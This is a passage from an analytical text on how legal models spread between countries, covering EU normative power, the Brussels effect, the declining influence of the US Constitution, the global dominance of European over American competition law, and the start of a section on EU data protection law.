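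Manners treats a leader's loss of its central place as a sign that it is acting for the sake of the norm. He has in mind norms such as human rights, for which the EU itself cites United Nations and Council of Europe texts. The EU has no special authority to interpret those texts, so it would have little role left once everyone accepted them. The prediction that the leader loses its place is less convincing for rules the EU writes itself, because the EU would still amend and enforce them after others copied them.

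### Hegemony as a continuing struggle

Diez (2021), in *The EU in a Changing World Order*, argues that the kind of normative power Manners described is over. In the early 2000s the EU helped bring the Kyoto Protocol on climate change into force and establish the International Criminal Court, often in confrontation with the United States. In 2015 it had to accept the Paris climate agreement, which relied on national pledges instead of the binding targets the EU preferred. Diez attributes the earlier successes largely to a "liberal moment" after the Cold War. If he is right, the EU lost influence because international politics changed, and others copying its rules had little to do with it.

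Diez had earlier proposed interpreting normative power as hegemony. Unlike Ikenberry and Kupchan, he uses the word in the sense given to it by the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. For Gramsci, a group has hegemony when others consent to its view of what the problems are and which solutions are acceptable. That consent is always provisional, because rival groups keep trying to replace the dominant view with their own.

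On this reading, we need not settle whether the EU acts from principle or self-interest, a question that has occupied many of Manners's critics. When the EU promotes strict environmental standards abroad, it may believe in them and also want foreign competitors to bear the same costs as European firms. The struggle over meaning also takes place inside the EU. Its members had reached no consensus on minority rights when they made respect for minorities a condition of entry in 1993. After demanding this of applicants, they found it harder to ignore at home, and governments such as France's later had to defend their treatment of Roma.

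Wide adoption gives a leader a temporary advantage because others argue in its vocabulary. Russia's use of the "responsibility to protect" shows that a rival can keep the words and change what they permit. Diez's proposal is weak because it fits almost any outcome, since one can describe either a gain or a loss as the latest stage of the struggle. It can be tested only where the leader and a rival define the same term differently and adopters have to choose between the two definitions.

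### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a form of influence that doesn't require anyone to agree with the leader. She named it the Brussels effect in an article of 2012 and developed it in a book with the same title in 2020. The EU regulates its own market, and companies then apply its rules elsewhere because that is easier than following several sets of rules. Bradford lists five conditions:

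- The market must be so large that companies would lose more by leaving it than by complying. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants.
- The regulator needs the capacity to write detailed rules and punish violations.
- The rules must be stringent. A product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold under looser ones, while the reverse is not true.
- The target of regulation must be unable to move away. A company cannot relocate European consumers, but a bank can move its trading to escape a tax on financial transactions.
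- Production or conduct must be hard to divide by market, so that one version for the whole world costs less than a separate version for Europe.

Apple's response to two EU laws shows how much the last condition matters. A 2022 EU law required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024. Apple objected that this would hold back innovation, but from September 2023 it put the port on its new iPhones worldwide. The Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow rival app stores on its phones. Apple did so in March 2024, but only for users in the EU, because software can work differently depending on where the user is. Apple also had more to lose from rival app stores than from a new port, so the ease of limiting the change to the EU was probably not its only reason for doing so.

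Worldwide compliance by companies gives a leader such as the EU unusually secure influence. The companies take the rule directly from the EU, so they have to adjust when the EU amends it or a European court reinterprets it, whether or not they admire the rule. But their compliance depends on the value of the European market, which may fall relative to others as Asian economies grow. The EU would then lose influence because its economic weight had declined, whether or not other countries had copied its laws.

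Bradford distinguishes this "de facto" effect from a "de jure" one, in which other states pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that already bears the cost of EU rules has a reason to ask its own government to impose them on competitors that sell only at home. Governments may also copy an EU law simply because the text is already written.

Foreign laws modeled on EU rules extend the EU's influence to companies that never sell in Europe, but they can also reduce the need to look to the EU for guidance. Since 2015, South Korea has had a chemicals law similar to the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. A manufacturer that has registered a substance with the European Chemicals Agency must register it again in Korea, where officials decide whether the data are sufficient. If the EU amends REACH, the Korean law stays the same until Korea changes it.

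An adopter can even become stricter than the leader. From 2019 Korea required companies to register new chemical substances in quantities of 100 kilograms a year or more, whereas the EU's threshold was one tonne. A company that wanted one procedure for both markets had to design it around the Korean figure. In 2025, after complaints from its own industry, Korea raised its threshold to one tonne as well. The EU rule therefore still served as a point of comparison, although the EU could not make Korea return to it.

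The EU can create such power by rewarding countries whose laws stay close to its own. For example, it lets personal data flow freely from Europe to countries that it decides protect the data well enough. Without such a reward, nothing in Bradford's account guarantees that foreign legislators will keep following the EU after copying its laws.

### Who writes the next version

For many technical standards, a private international organisation decides what the next version will contain, so neither the original leader nor the adopters decide alone. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, studies three such organisations: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write product standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board.

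They found that a country's influence in these bodies depends heavily on how well its own institutions prepare it to take part. Its companies need to hear about a proposal while they can still change it, and then present a common position. European countries do this well for product standards, because each has a central standards organisation that collects industry's views and passes them on. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations that are only loosely coordinated, so American companies often learned of proposals late or contradicted each other.

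In accounting the advantage was reversed. The United States had a single standard-setter backed by its financial regulator, while Europe had a variety of national traditions, so American companies were better placed than most European ones to influence the international board. But the EU required its listed companies to use the board's standards from 2005, and the United States never required its own to do so. The EU supplied a large share of the adopters but had less say over the standards than the United States, which had not adopted them.

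General economic power cannot easily explain this pattern, because the same two economies came out ahead in different fields. Copying cannot easily explain it either. A leader that hands its standard to an international body may lose control simply because others are better organised there, regardless of how many had adopted the standard before. Büthe and Mattli's evidence comes largely from surveys of companies, which may misjudge their own influence. Their argument also applies mainly to technical rules that committees revise regularly, and much less to a norm such as abolishing the death penalty.

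### What each account predicts

None of these scholars used the four measures of influence, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Account | Reach | Direct-source share | Following of later changes | Authority over meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialisation | Outlasts the leader's material power | High among elites the leader trained | High while the leader keeps to its own norm | High at first, then uncertain | Adopters drop the rule as soon as aid or troops leave |
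| Normative power | Grows until the norm seems ordinary | Falls as adopters cite universal texts | Low once the norm is settled | Rests with international bodies | States adopt the norm only in return for membership or money |
| Hegemony as struggle | Wide, at least in vocabulary | No clear prediction | Depends on who wins the latest dispute | Always open to challenge | The leader's meaning survives for decades though it has stopped defending it against rivals |
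| Brussels effect through companies | As wide as the companies' sales | Close to total | Fast | High where access to the EU market is at stake | Companies make a separate version for Europe even where this costs more |
| Brussels effect through legislation | Grows with each new law | Falls if later states copy the copies | Slow and partial without a reward | Shifts to national regulators and courts | Adopters promptly copy amendments and follow EU rulings without any reward |
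| Standard-setting bodies | Depends on who adopts the body's standards | Low, since adopters copy the body | High for the body's changes | Greatest for the best organised | Poorly organised countries regularly get their way |

These predictions differ most when a leader relaxes its own rule. Companies that followed the rule only to sell in the leader's market can relax their practices everywhere at once. Elites who have come to believe in the rule may keep it, as Japan kept its constitutional limits on the use of force after the United States had changed its mind. In states that copied the rule into law, it stays in force until they repeal it, and companies that operate there must keep complying. Widespread copying therefore prolongs the influence of the leader's original decision but reduces the leader's control, because the rule becomes harder to withdraw.

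## The United States Constitution as a model for other countries

In the nineteenth century, several Latin American countries took much of their constitutional law from the United States. Argentina in 1853 and Brazil in 1891 copied large sections of the US Constitution word for word. In 1987, on the document's 200th anniversary, *Time* magazine claimed that 160 of the world's 170 nations had modelled their constitutions on it. But in 2012 US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg told Egyptian television that she would not look to the US Constitution if she were drafting a constitution that year.

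Drafters of a constitution can usually depart from the American text without losing access to a market, so their choices are better evidence of a model's appeal than a phone maker's compliance with EU rules is.

### Sixty years of data

Law and Versteeg (2012), in *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, examined 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2006. They checked each one for 60 provisions, mostly rights such as freedom of religion or the right to a lawyer. They then scored the similarity of every pair of constitutions from −1 (opposite content) to 1 (identical content).

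Average similarity to the US Constitution was 0.30 in 1946, peaked at 0.31 in 1981 and fell to 0.26 by 2006. The US text did not change on any of the 60 provisions during this time, so the fall came entirely from other countries rewriting their constitutions or writing their first. The fall is small but statistically significant, and most of it came after 1990, when dozens of countries were writing new constitutions and the United States was the only remaining superpower.

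Meanwhile, the world's constitutions came to share more provisions. By 2006, 25 of the 60 provisions each appeared in at least 70% of constitutions. Law and Versteeg treat these 25 as a "generic bill of rights", and the average constitution has become more similar to it. The US Constitution lacks 11 of the 25, including women's rights (in 91% of constitutions) and the presumption of innocence (74%). American courts do recognise the presumption of innocence, but the index covers only the written text.

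Features of the American system of government have also become less common in other countries. The share of countries with a federal system peaked at 22% in the early twentieth century and later settled at about 12%. Presidential government is less common among democracies than it was just after the Second World War.

Many countries have adopted the American principle of judicial review, the power of judges to strike down unconstitutional laws, but in a form developed in Europe. The share of constitutions that explicitly provide for judicial review rose from 25% in 1946 to 82% in 2006. At the end of the Second World War, over 80% of constitution makers preferred the American form, in which ordinary courts decide constitutional questions during ordinary lawsuits. By the mid-1990s, more than half had chosen a form that the jurist Hans Kelsen devised for Austria, which reserves these questions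 for a special constitutional court. This court can often rule on a law without waiting for a lawsuit. New democracies liked this form because they distrusted judges appointed under the old regime.

Law and Versteeg also looked for a successor to the US Constitution, and found partial support only for Canada. Its 1982 Charter of Rights and Freedoms departed from the constitutions of other common law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. Those constitutions then became more similar to Canada's. By 2006 their average similarity to it was 0.50, compared with 0.41 for the US Constitution. Outside this group, similarity to Canada barely rose and stayed below its level before 1982. Law and Versteeg found no sign that other countries had widely imitated the constitutions of Germany, South Africa or India. Human rights treaties did not seem to lead the trend either, since countries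 were already adopting many of the rights in the regional treaties before these took effect.

### What the similarity score measures

The score is Pearson's phi, a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no data. To calculate it for a leader and an adopter, one sorts the 60 provisions into four cells:

- *a* is the number of provisions in both constitutions.
- *b* is the number in the leader's constitution only.
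- *c* is the number in the adopter's constitution only.
- *d* is the number in neither.

The formula is then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))

Cells *a* and *d* count agreements, and *b* and *c* count disagreements. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose the leader's constitution contains 15 of the 60 provisions, and four adopters treat it differently:

| What the adopter does | a | b | c | d | φ |
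|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 15 and adds nothing | 15 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 1.00 |
| Keeps all 15 and adds 10 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 0.68 |
| Keeps all 15 and adds 25 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Drops 7 and adds nothing | 8 | 7 | 0 | 45 | 0.68 |

In the second row, for example, φ is (15 × 35) / √(15 × 45 × 25 × 35), or about 0.68. The second and third adopters kept all of the leader's provisions, yet they score well below 1. The fourth dropped almost half of those provisions and scores the same as the second. A falling score therefore can't show whether adopters are adding to a model or abandoning it.

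Law and Versteeg also report how common each provision was in each decade, which makes it possible to separate the two. Their itemised comparison lists 20 provisions in the US text, though they count 21 elsewhere. Adding up the share of constitutions that contain each provision gives the average number per constitution, which rose from about 9.6 of the 20 in 1946 to 14.8 in 2006. For the 40 provisions that the US text lacks, the average rose from about 8.4 to 19.3.

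The average constitution gained about five provisions found in the US text, but became less similar to it because it also gained about eleven others. Of the 20 US provisions, only the right to bear arms became rarer, falling from 8% of constitutions to 2%. These figures don't show where any country found its provisions; a guarantee of religious freedom, for example, could have come from many places. They also compare 63 constitutions in 1946 with 188 in 2006, many from countries that did not exist in 1946. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a general rejection of American rights.

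### Adding to a model and rejecting it

The reply by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012), *Comments on Law and Versteeg's The Declining Influence*, centres on the difference between adding provisions and rejecting them. They regard additions as modernisation, and only the removal of old provisions as a loss of influence. They compare the US Constitution to a manual typewriter. On a checklist of modern features, a typewriter would be about as similar to a personal computer as a telephone is, even though the computer's role in writing documents descends from the typewriter's.

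They also date the decline much earlier. They compared which of 75 topics each constitution written since 1789 covers. The similarity of Latin American constitutions to the US text peaked in the mid-nineteenth century, and in a worldwide sample the decline began around 1900. For rights alone, similarity fell by about 0.0025 a year among constitutions written between 1900 and 1950, and by about 0.0015 a year among later ones. The 1981 peak was therefore a small rise within a much longer decline.

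Elkins and colleagues attribute the long decline to the Constitution's age. Drafters take most of a constitution's content from the ideas of their own time, and the text changes slowly afterwards. In the group's studies, the number of years between two constitutions is the most consistent predictor of how similar they are. Rights also tend to accumulate, because few politicians want to argue for removing one. An eighteenth-century text will therefore become less typical as long as other countries keep inventing rights, however much they admire it.

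They therefore think it fairer to compare the US text with others of its era, on rights already in circulation then. They identified 23 such rights and chose Spain's Cádiz Constitution of 1812 as one comparison, because it also influenced nineteenth-century Latin America. On these rights, the average similarity of Latin American constitutions to the US text rose from −0.04 to 0.04 across the centuries, while their similarity to the Cádiz Constitution fell from −0.11 to −0.16.

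The American list of rights has thus lasted better than the Spanish one, but a score of 0.04 shows almost no resemblance, since zero means no association. The Cádiz Constitution was also in force for a much shorter time, which may have hurt its reputation. The choice of rights is another problem, because in one description of their method, Elkins and colleagues include only rights found in at least 25% of constitutions in every half-century. That rule would exclude any right that most countries once had and later abandoned, even though the test should detect such rejections.

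Minor details are more persuasive evidence of copying. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35 years old. Of the 534 constitutions that set a minimum age for the head of state, 30% also use 35, making it the most common choice. Similarly, 37% of the 565 that set a minimum age for the lower house use the American figure of 25. There is no obvious reason to prefer 35 to 34 or 40, so many drafters probably took the number from an existing text. The phrase "We the People" appears in 14.7% of all constitutions but in 25.4% of those written since 1990. Other details did not spread as well. For example, US federal judges can serve for life, but most countries limit their judges' age or term.

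Copying an age limit shows only slight influence, however, and the argument about adding is weaker for systems of government than for rights. A country can add a right to health care and keep freedom of speech, but a country that gives constitutional questions to a special court has chosen that court over the American arrangement. The shift to European-style courts is therefore better evidence of lost influence than the fall in the rights score. The decline of federalism is less clear evidence, because many countries that became independent after 1945 are too small to need a federal system.

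Choudhry (2012), in *Method in Comparative Constitutional Law*, asked whether the similarity score was the right measure of convergence, and how such statistics should relate to close studies of a few countries. Law and Versteeg (2012), in *Debating the Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, accepted much of their critics' argument, including the call for a wider range of methods, and attributed some of the disagreement to emphasis and framing. Both sides agree that the US text has become less typical. They disagree about whether that amounts to a loss of influence, and Law and Versteeg have the better case on rights.

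### Did copying displace the United States?

If other countries stopped needing the United States as a model once they had copied its constitution, its influence should have fallen after they copied it, and fallen most where they copied most. Latin America seems to fit this pattern. Its countries copied heavily from the US Constitution in the nineteenth century, but by 2006 the constitutions of Peru, Argentina and Venezuela had negative scores for similarity to it. In Law and Versteeg's statistical model, being in Latin America predicts lower similarity to the US Constitution even after accounting for other differences.

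But Latin American countries also replace their constitutions unusually often, which gives them more chances to add new rights. Their sharpest move away from the American model began in the 1980s, about 130 years after Argentina copied it. Liberia's history doesn't fit the idea that copying the model leads countries away from it either. A Harvard law professor wrote its 1847 constitution, and just before a revision in 1983, its similarity to the US text was still 0.82, the highest of any country.

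The copying explanation also predicts that adopters would gain influence as models for others. Law and Versteeg found no country that had replaced the United States as a model worldwide, although none of the four countries they tested was Latin American. They conclude that the common core of rights developed in many places at once.

A general decline in American power does not convincingly explain why other countries' constitutions have become less similar to that of the United States. Jackson, in *Comment on Law and Versteeg*, connects the attention their finding received to a wider anxiety about the position of the United States in the world. But similarity fell throughout the first half of the twentieth century, as the United States became a great power, and again in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Countries that sent troops to support the United States in Afghanistan or Iraq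 moved away from its constitution even more than other countries did.

The age of the text fits the evidence better. Law and Versteeg compare the US Constitution to an old operating system that existing users may sensibly keep patching but nobody would install on a new machine. It has gained no new rights in over a century, while the average constitution now contains 34 of the 60 provisions on the index. In any given year, the average constitution has a 38% chance of being amended. The United States amended its own only once in the forty years before 2012, with an amendment first proposed in 1789.

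In their article, they list this as one of five possible causes and admit they can only speculate. Versteeg was more confident in an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, where she named the Constitution itself as the most likely cause.

A constitution that is easier to amend doesn't necessarily stay typical. Norway's dates from 1814, and Norwegians amended it five times between 1989 and 1993 alone. Yet in 2006 it was among the five constitutions least similar to the generic bill of rights, with a score of 0.18. Even with an easier procedure, Americans might not have added rights to health care or housing, which conflict with the country's libertarian constitutional tradition. The United States became less typical because it did not add the rights that other countries were adding, and the difficulty of amendment only partly explains why it didn't.

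Copying may still have contributed indirectly to the United States losing its central place. According to *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* (2016), existing constitutions provide a baseline to which drafters add new provisions. As written constitutions spread, more countries had a baseline of their own from which they could develop constitutional rights without American help. But this displaced the United States only because its own constitution hardly changed.

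### Influence on the four measures

The US Constitution's reach is wide and has probably grown. Almost 90% of countries now have a written constitution that judges can enforce in some way, an idea that owes much to the United States. The average constitution also contains more of the rights in the US text than it did in 1946. American institutions have spread much less, especially federalism and the American form of judicial review.

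The share of constitutions that drew directly on the US text is unknown, and similarity scores are a poor guide to it. Tonga's constitution has the second-highest similarity to the US text, at 0.75, yet historical evidence suggests its drafters relied more on the constitutions of the Kingdom of Hawaii. Britain used the European Convention on Human Rights as a prototype for the constitutions of more than twenty former colonies.

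*The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (Rockmore, Fang and colleagues, 2017) uses statistical patterns in the wording of 591 constitutions to reconstruct who borrowed from whom. The resulting network goes back to the US Constitution, but it also contains a few other highly influential texts, some of which earlier scholars had overlooked. This suggests many countries received American ideas through intermediaries. The US text is the oldest in the collection, so its place at the root of the network partly reflects its date.

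It is hard to judge whether other countries follow later changes to the US Constitution, because there have been so few. One possible example is the Twenty-Second Amendment, which in 1951 limited presidents to two elected terms. Historically, the most common rule elsewhere barred consecutive terms but allowed a former president to return later. Elkins and colleagues report that the American version has since become the most common. Other countries may have adopted it for their own reasons, such as experience with presidents who kept returning to office.

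The United States never had formal authority over how other countries interpret borrowed constitutional language, since American rulings don't bind foreign courts, and its informal authority has probably declined. Drafters in India and Canada knew the American interpretation of "due process of law" well and chose their words to exclude it. India's drafters avoided the phrase in the 1940s because the US Supreme Court had used it to strike down labour laws, and Canada's drafters took similar care before 1982.

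Foreign judges also seem to cite American decisions less. Law and Versteeg mention an informal count from 1998, in which Canada's Supreme Court had cited US Supreme Court decisions made since 1986 in fewer than half as many cases as it had cited decisions from the 1950s and 1960s. The count exaggerates the change, because the later US court was still issuing decisions in 1998. But Australian state courts also cited US federal courts less over the twentieth century, and a study of rights cases in New Zealand found more citations of Canada's Supreme Court than of the American one.

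## Competition law: from the American to the European model

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what companies may do to avoid competing. It covers mergers, the conduct of companies that dominate their market, and agreements between companies, such as price-fixing cartels. The United States pioneered it with the Sherman Act of 1890, and American ideas helped to shape the rules that the EU's founding members agreed in 1957. Half a century later, most other countries' competition laws resembled the European rules more than the American ones. The EU had thus overtaken the United States as a model for other countries, which no country that copied the US Constitution has done.

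### Two ways to write the same prohibition

The first section of the Sherman Act bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Read literally, this would cover many ordinary business deals, so in 1911 the Supreme Court limited it to unreasonable restraints. Judges have been working out what counts as unreasonable ever since. The Clayton Act of 1914 added control of mergers. The Department of Justice has to go to a federal court to stop a merger. Private parties can sue for three times their losses, and members of a cartel can go to prison.

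The European rules give examples of what they prohibit, and detailed regulations supplement them. An agency, the European Commission, investigates companies, decides whether they broke the rules and fines those that did. Courts become involved only if a company appeals. EU law does not provide for prison sentences.

The two systems also have different aims. Since the 1970s, American antitrust has focused almost entirely on efficiency and consumer welfare. EU law protects consumers too, but it was also meant to keep companies from rebuilding the trade barriers that member states had removed, and it has sometimes considered small firms and jobs. It bans dominant companies from charging unfairly high prices, which no American antitrust statute expressly does.

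### Counting provisions and phrases

Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, measured which model other countries followed. They collected the competition laws that 126 countries had adopted by 2010, including relevant clauses in criminal codes and constitutions. Two law students checked each law for 36 provisions, such as prison sentences or a duty to notify the authorities of a merger, and a third resolved their disagreements.

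Bradford and colleagues compared provisions using the same similarity score as Law and Versteeg. For wording, they looked for three distinctive phrases from the American statutes, such as "substantially lessen competition", and six from the European rules, such as "abuse by one or more undertakings of a dominant position". Their main results leave out EU members, which have to align their laws with the EU's anyway.

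| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of provisions at the start | 0.29 (1950) | 0.06 (when it first had a law) |
| Average similarity of provisions, 2010 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Countries with provisions closer to this model, 1985 | 11 | 17 |
| Same, 2000 | 25 | 59 |
| Same, 2010 | 22 | 71 |
| Countries using only this model's phrases, 1960 | 22% | 0% |
| Same, 2010 | 10% | 51% |

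The EU's average score caught up with the American one within about a decade and pulled well ahead after 1990. Countries followed the EU on anticompetitive agreements and on the general structure of the law from the 1960s, but followed it on dominant companies only from the 1990s. On mergers, the two models were almost level in 2010 because their rules had become very similar.

The American model lost share mainly because new adopters chose the EU model, not because earlier followers abandoned it. Between 1985 and 2010, the number of countries closer to the American model doubled, but their share fell from 39% to 24%.

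A score based on statutes could understate American influence, since much American law is in court decisions. Bradford and colleagues therefore recoded US law to include the decisions in a leading casebook, and the similarity of other countries' laws to it still declined. They also checked whether countries with similar economies had arrived at similar laws on their own. Population, income per person and level of democracy were poor predictors of whether a country's law was closer to the EU's, which makes copying more likely but does not prove it.

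The jump after 1990 is harder to interpret because the EU introduced merger control only in that year, and seven of the 36 provisions concern mergers. A country that already had merger control could become more similar to the EU without changing its own law, while a country without it could become less similar. The average scores don't separate these effects from copying. Shared phrases are better evidence of copying, because a country is unlikely to arrive at "object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition" by itself. By 2010, the laws of 48 countries contained that phrase or something very close to it.

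### Why countries chose the European text

Bradford and colleagues think the EU both pushed its model on others and had a model that others wanted. It pushed the model mostly through trade agreements. By 2010 the EU had signed 88 with non-member countries, and 64 of these required the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no competition statute before it negotiated a customs union with the EU. The 1995 agreement required Turkey's competition law to be compatible with the EU's, and the law Turkey adopted had a similarity score of 0.46.

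The United States had signed only 18 trade agreements, 15 of which mentioned competition in some form. It was interested in exporting its law, but it relied mainly on persuasion, and American officials feared that trade bargaining would divert antitrust policy from efficiency. The two powers therefore differed more in how many agreements they signed and what they demanded in them than in the share that mentioned competition.

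Joining the EU is a weaker explanation for these results because the main figures exclude member states, though they include countries that hoped to join, such as Turkey and Croatia. The Brussels effect may have added pressure. A merger that the EU blocks usually cannot go ahead anywhere, so a more lenient authority gains little by approving it.

Countries with fewer commercial ties to Europe also copied its law, and market access doesn't explain why. Bradford and colleagues argue that a detailed text is easier to copy, especially for a country with inexperienced officials and judges. A government that copies the Sherman Act gets a few sentences and needs courts able to develop them, whereas the European rules spell out much more. They also exist in French, Spanish and Portuguese, which helps legislators in Latin America and French-speaking Africa.

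A survey in Bradford, Chilton and Lancieri's *The Chicago School's Limited Influence on International Antitrust* supports this explanation. They asked experts from 86 countries how much courts contribute to developing competition law, and the answers indicated a large role in only twelve countries. The American form, which relies on courts, therefore suited few legal systems. But nobody has tested directly whether countries with weaker courts were more likely to choose the European text. Researchers can also detect borrowing from a detailed law more easily than borrowing from a short one.

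Colonial and legal ties often determined which version of the European rules a country used. Ecuador copied Spain's law almost word for word, while Hong Kong and Singapore borrowed heavily from Britain's. Much of the content of both the Spanish and British laws came from the EU.

A country's legal family explains less about which model its competition law resembles. Australia, Canada and New Zealand share the common law tradition with the United States and have remained closer to the American model. But India also belongs to that tradition, and its law is closer to the EU's. Japan is outside the common law tradition, yet its law, which dates from the American occupation, is closer to the American model.

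Finally, the European model let governments promise something to more people. Bradford and colleagues found that 61 jurisdictions included non-economic aims in their first competition law. South Africa's aims include increasing the ownership stakes of historically disadvantaged groups. A parliament that distrusts free markets is more likely to pass such a law than a law concerned only with efficiency. But the EU itself has moved closer to the American focus on consumer welfare, so some governments may have chosen its model for aims the EU was already giving up.

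### Did the copy displace the original?

EU competition law drew on American antitrust. In 1951 six European states created the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. Robert Bowie, a Harvard law professor who worked for the American High Commissioner in Germany, drafted its competition articles, and a French jurist rewrote them in a European legal style. The competition rules in the 1957 Treaty of Rome also owed much to German ideas about controlling economic power, so they differed from the Sherman Act in more than wording.

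The history partly fits the argument that a leader loses its central place because others copy its rules. The United States lost its place after the EU adopted American rules, and it lost it to the EU. But the EU did not pull clearly ahead until more than thirty years after adopting them.

Most of the EU's advantages came from its departures from the American model: detailed rules, enforcement by an agency, a wider set of aims, and the demand that other countries adopt a competition law in return for market access. A European law written without American influence would probably have spread just as well if it had the same form and the same trade agreements behind it.

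Merger control is the best evidence for the copying argument. The United States had regulated mergers since 1914 and was the leading model until the EU adopted its own merger rules. After that, a government could take a complete competition law from Europe. The EU became a more competitive model by adding rules the United States had pioneered, though it also had reasons within Europe to want merger control.

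The United States may also have given up its own standard. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018) found in *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets* that American markets were more competitive than European ones until the 1990s, but that European markets have since had lower concentration and lower excess profits. Governments that wanted strict control of large companies had less reason to follow the American model by the time most of them were writing their laws. This may have helped the EU, but it can't explain the whole decline, because similarity to the American statutes had been falling slowly since 1950.

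Copying therefore explains only part of the shift from the American to the European model. American antitrust helped to create the European model, which prevailed because it was easier to export and Europe had more to offer the countries that adopted it. The collapse of communism also created many new market economies that needed a competition law just when the European model was complete.

### American economics in European packaging

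American influence on competition law may have lasted longer in the economic analysis that officials use to apply statutes than in the statutes themselves. The best-known American contribution to this analysis is the Chicago School, a group of scholars associated with the University of Chicago whose influence peaked in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that authorities should judge business conduct by its effects on efficiency, concentrate on cartels and large mergers between competitors, and otherwise trust markets to correct themselves.

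American methods of competition analysis spread more widely than the conclusions Americans drew from them. Most competition authorities now define a market by testing whether a monopolist could profitably impose a small but lasting price increase. This test became established in the United States, and the EU adopted it in 1997. In 2002 EU judges overturned three of the European Commission's merger prohibitions and criticised its economic reasoning. The Commission then relied more on economic analysis.

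According to Bradford, Chilton and Lancieri, 63% of countries with a competition law banned unfair pricing in 2010, and 72% banned charging different customers different prices. Chicago School scholars thought authorities rarely needed to intervene against such conduct by dominant companies. Authorities around the world also opened more investigations into abuse of dominance than into cartels that year, the reverse of the Chicago School's priorities. These figures may understate the school's influence, because a country can adopt a way of analysing cases without writing it into a statute.

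American economic ideas spread most successfully after the EU had accepted them, and in the version it preferred. Initial research by Bradford and colleagues suggests the same pattern for merger guidelines, which explain how officials assess mergers, and leniency programmes, which reward cartel members for confessing. The United States pioneered both, but they spread worldwide only after the EU had adopted them. American officials and economists thus kept some influence over how others enforce competition law, but much of it came through the EU.

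By 2018 some Americans were worried about borrowing from European competition law. Manne (2018), in *Why US Antitrust Law Should Not Emulate European Competition Policy*, argued against it before a Senate subcommittee. Such borrowing would resemble the last of Lotman's stages, in which a receiver begins to send its own texts back to the source, but Manne's warning does not show that any took place.

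### Two leaders on the four measures

Whether the United States has kept its central place, measured by reach, depends on which laws count as descendants of its own. If European law counts, so does every copy of it, and American reach has never been wider. If only close resemblance counts, the EU is far ahead, with 71 non-member countries to the United States' 22. These counts stop in 2010, but ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, still describes European law as the usual model for the worldwide spread of competition law.

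The share of countries that drew directly on American law is low. In 2010 only about a quarter of countries outside the EU used any of the three American phrases, even counting those that mixed them with European ones. The share that drew directly on EU law is unknown, because a law copied from a member state also counts as European in wording. Ecuador's law, for example, counts as European whether its drafters worked from Spain's law or the EU treaty. For a long time the difference hardly mattered, because EU law kept its members' laws in line. It matters more for countries that copied Britain, whose courts have had greater freedom to depart from EU competition law since Brexit.

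Congress has since made relatively few changes to the provisions in the dataset, so foreign legislatures have had little to follow. American courts changed the law more, by becoming more tolerant of dominant companies, but most countries did not write that tolerance into their statutes.

The EU's followers have not all moved in the same direction. *Dynamic Diffusion* (Bradford, Chilton and Linos, 2022) compared each country's first competition law, or its law in 1958 if it already had one, with its law in 2010. It found that 47% of countries had kept or increased their agreement with the EU, 28% had moved away and 25% had not changed their law. The paper calls the first group "convergers", which is generous because the group includes countries that amended their law without getting any closer to the EU's.

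Richer and nearer countries were more likely to converge. *The Gravity of Legal Diffusion*, a companion study, puts the effect of moving from a small economy like Laos to a large one like South Korea at 0.09, or about three of the 36 provisions. Distance has a slightly smaller effect in the opposite direction. The study also gives the example of Iceland, which matched the EU on 21 provisions in 1993 and on 32 by 2010. But Iceland joined the European Economic Area in 1994, which gave it access to the EU's single market in return for applying many of its rules. Its convergence therefore illustrates the effect of a reward rather than voluntary loyalty.

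The United States has little authority over the meaning of competition laws that other countries modelled on Europe's. The EU has more, though it usually cannot enforce its interpretation. Indian courts and India's competition authority cite European decisions when they interpret Indian law. The court of the West African Economic and Monetary Union went further, holding that judges should read the union's founding treaty with reference to the Treaty of Rome and the case law of the EU's court.

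Adopters can also use European rules in ways that Europeans don't. The Commission very rarely accuses a company of charging excessive prices, but such cases have been common in Russia. *When Is IO Membership Just Cheap Talk* (2020) raises a more basic doubt about whether competition law, whichever model it follows, works as intended in the many adopting countries with weak administrations and widespread corruption.

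## Data protection: how the EU decides who has copied it well enough

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, such as medical files and browsing histories. Like competition law, it has spread worldwide largely in a European form. The EU can do little about a country that interprets a copied competition law in its own way, but it has a formal procedure for judging foreign data protection laws. Countries that pass can receive personal data from Europe freely, and the EU can withdraw that permission.

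### From Sweden's first law to 172 countries

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and West Germany and France followed within five years. By the 1990s, differences between European laws were hindering trade inside the single market. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 therefore set common rules for member states to write into their own laws. It also restricted the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection, because otherwise companies could have escaped the rules by moving their files abroad.

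The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. It kept most of the Directive's principles and added rights such as data portability, which lets people take their data to another service. Companies now have to report most data breaches within 72 hours, and the largest companies can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

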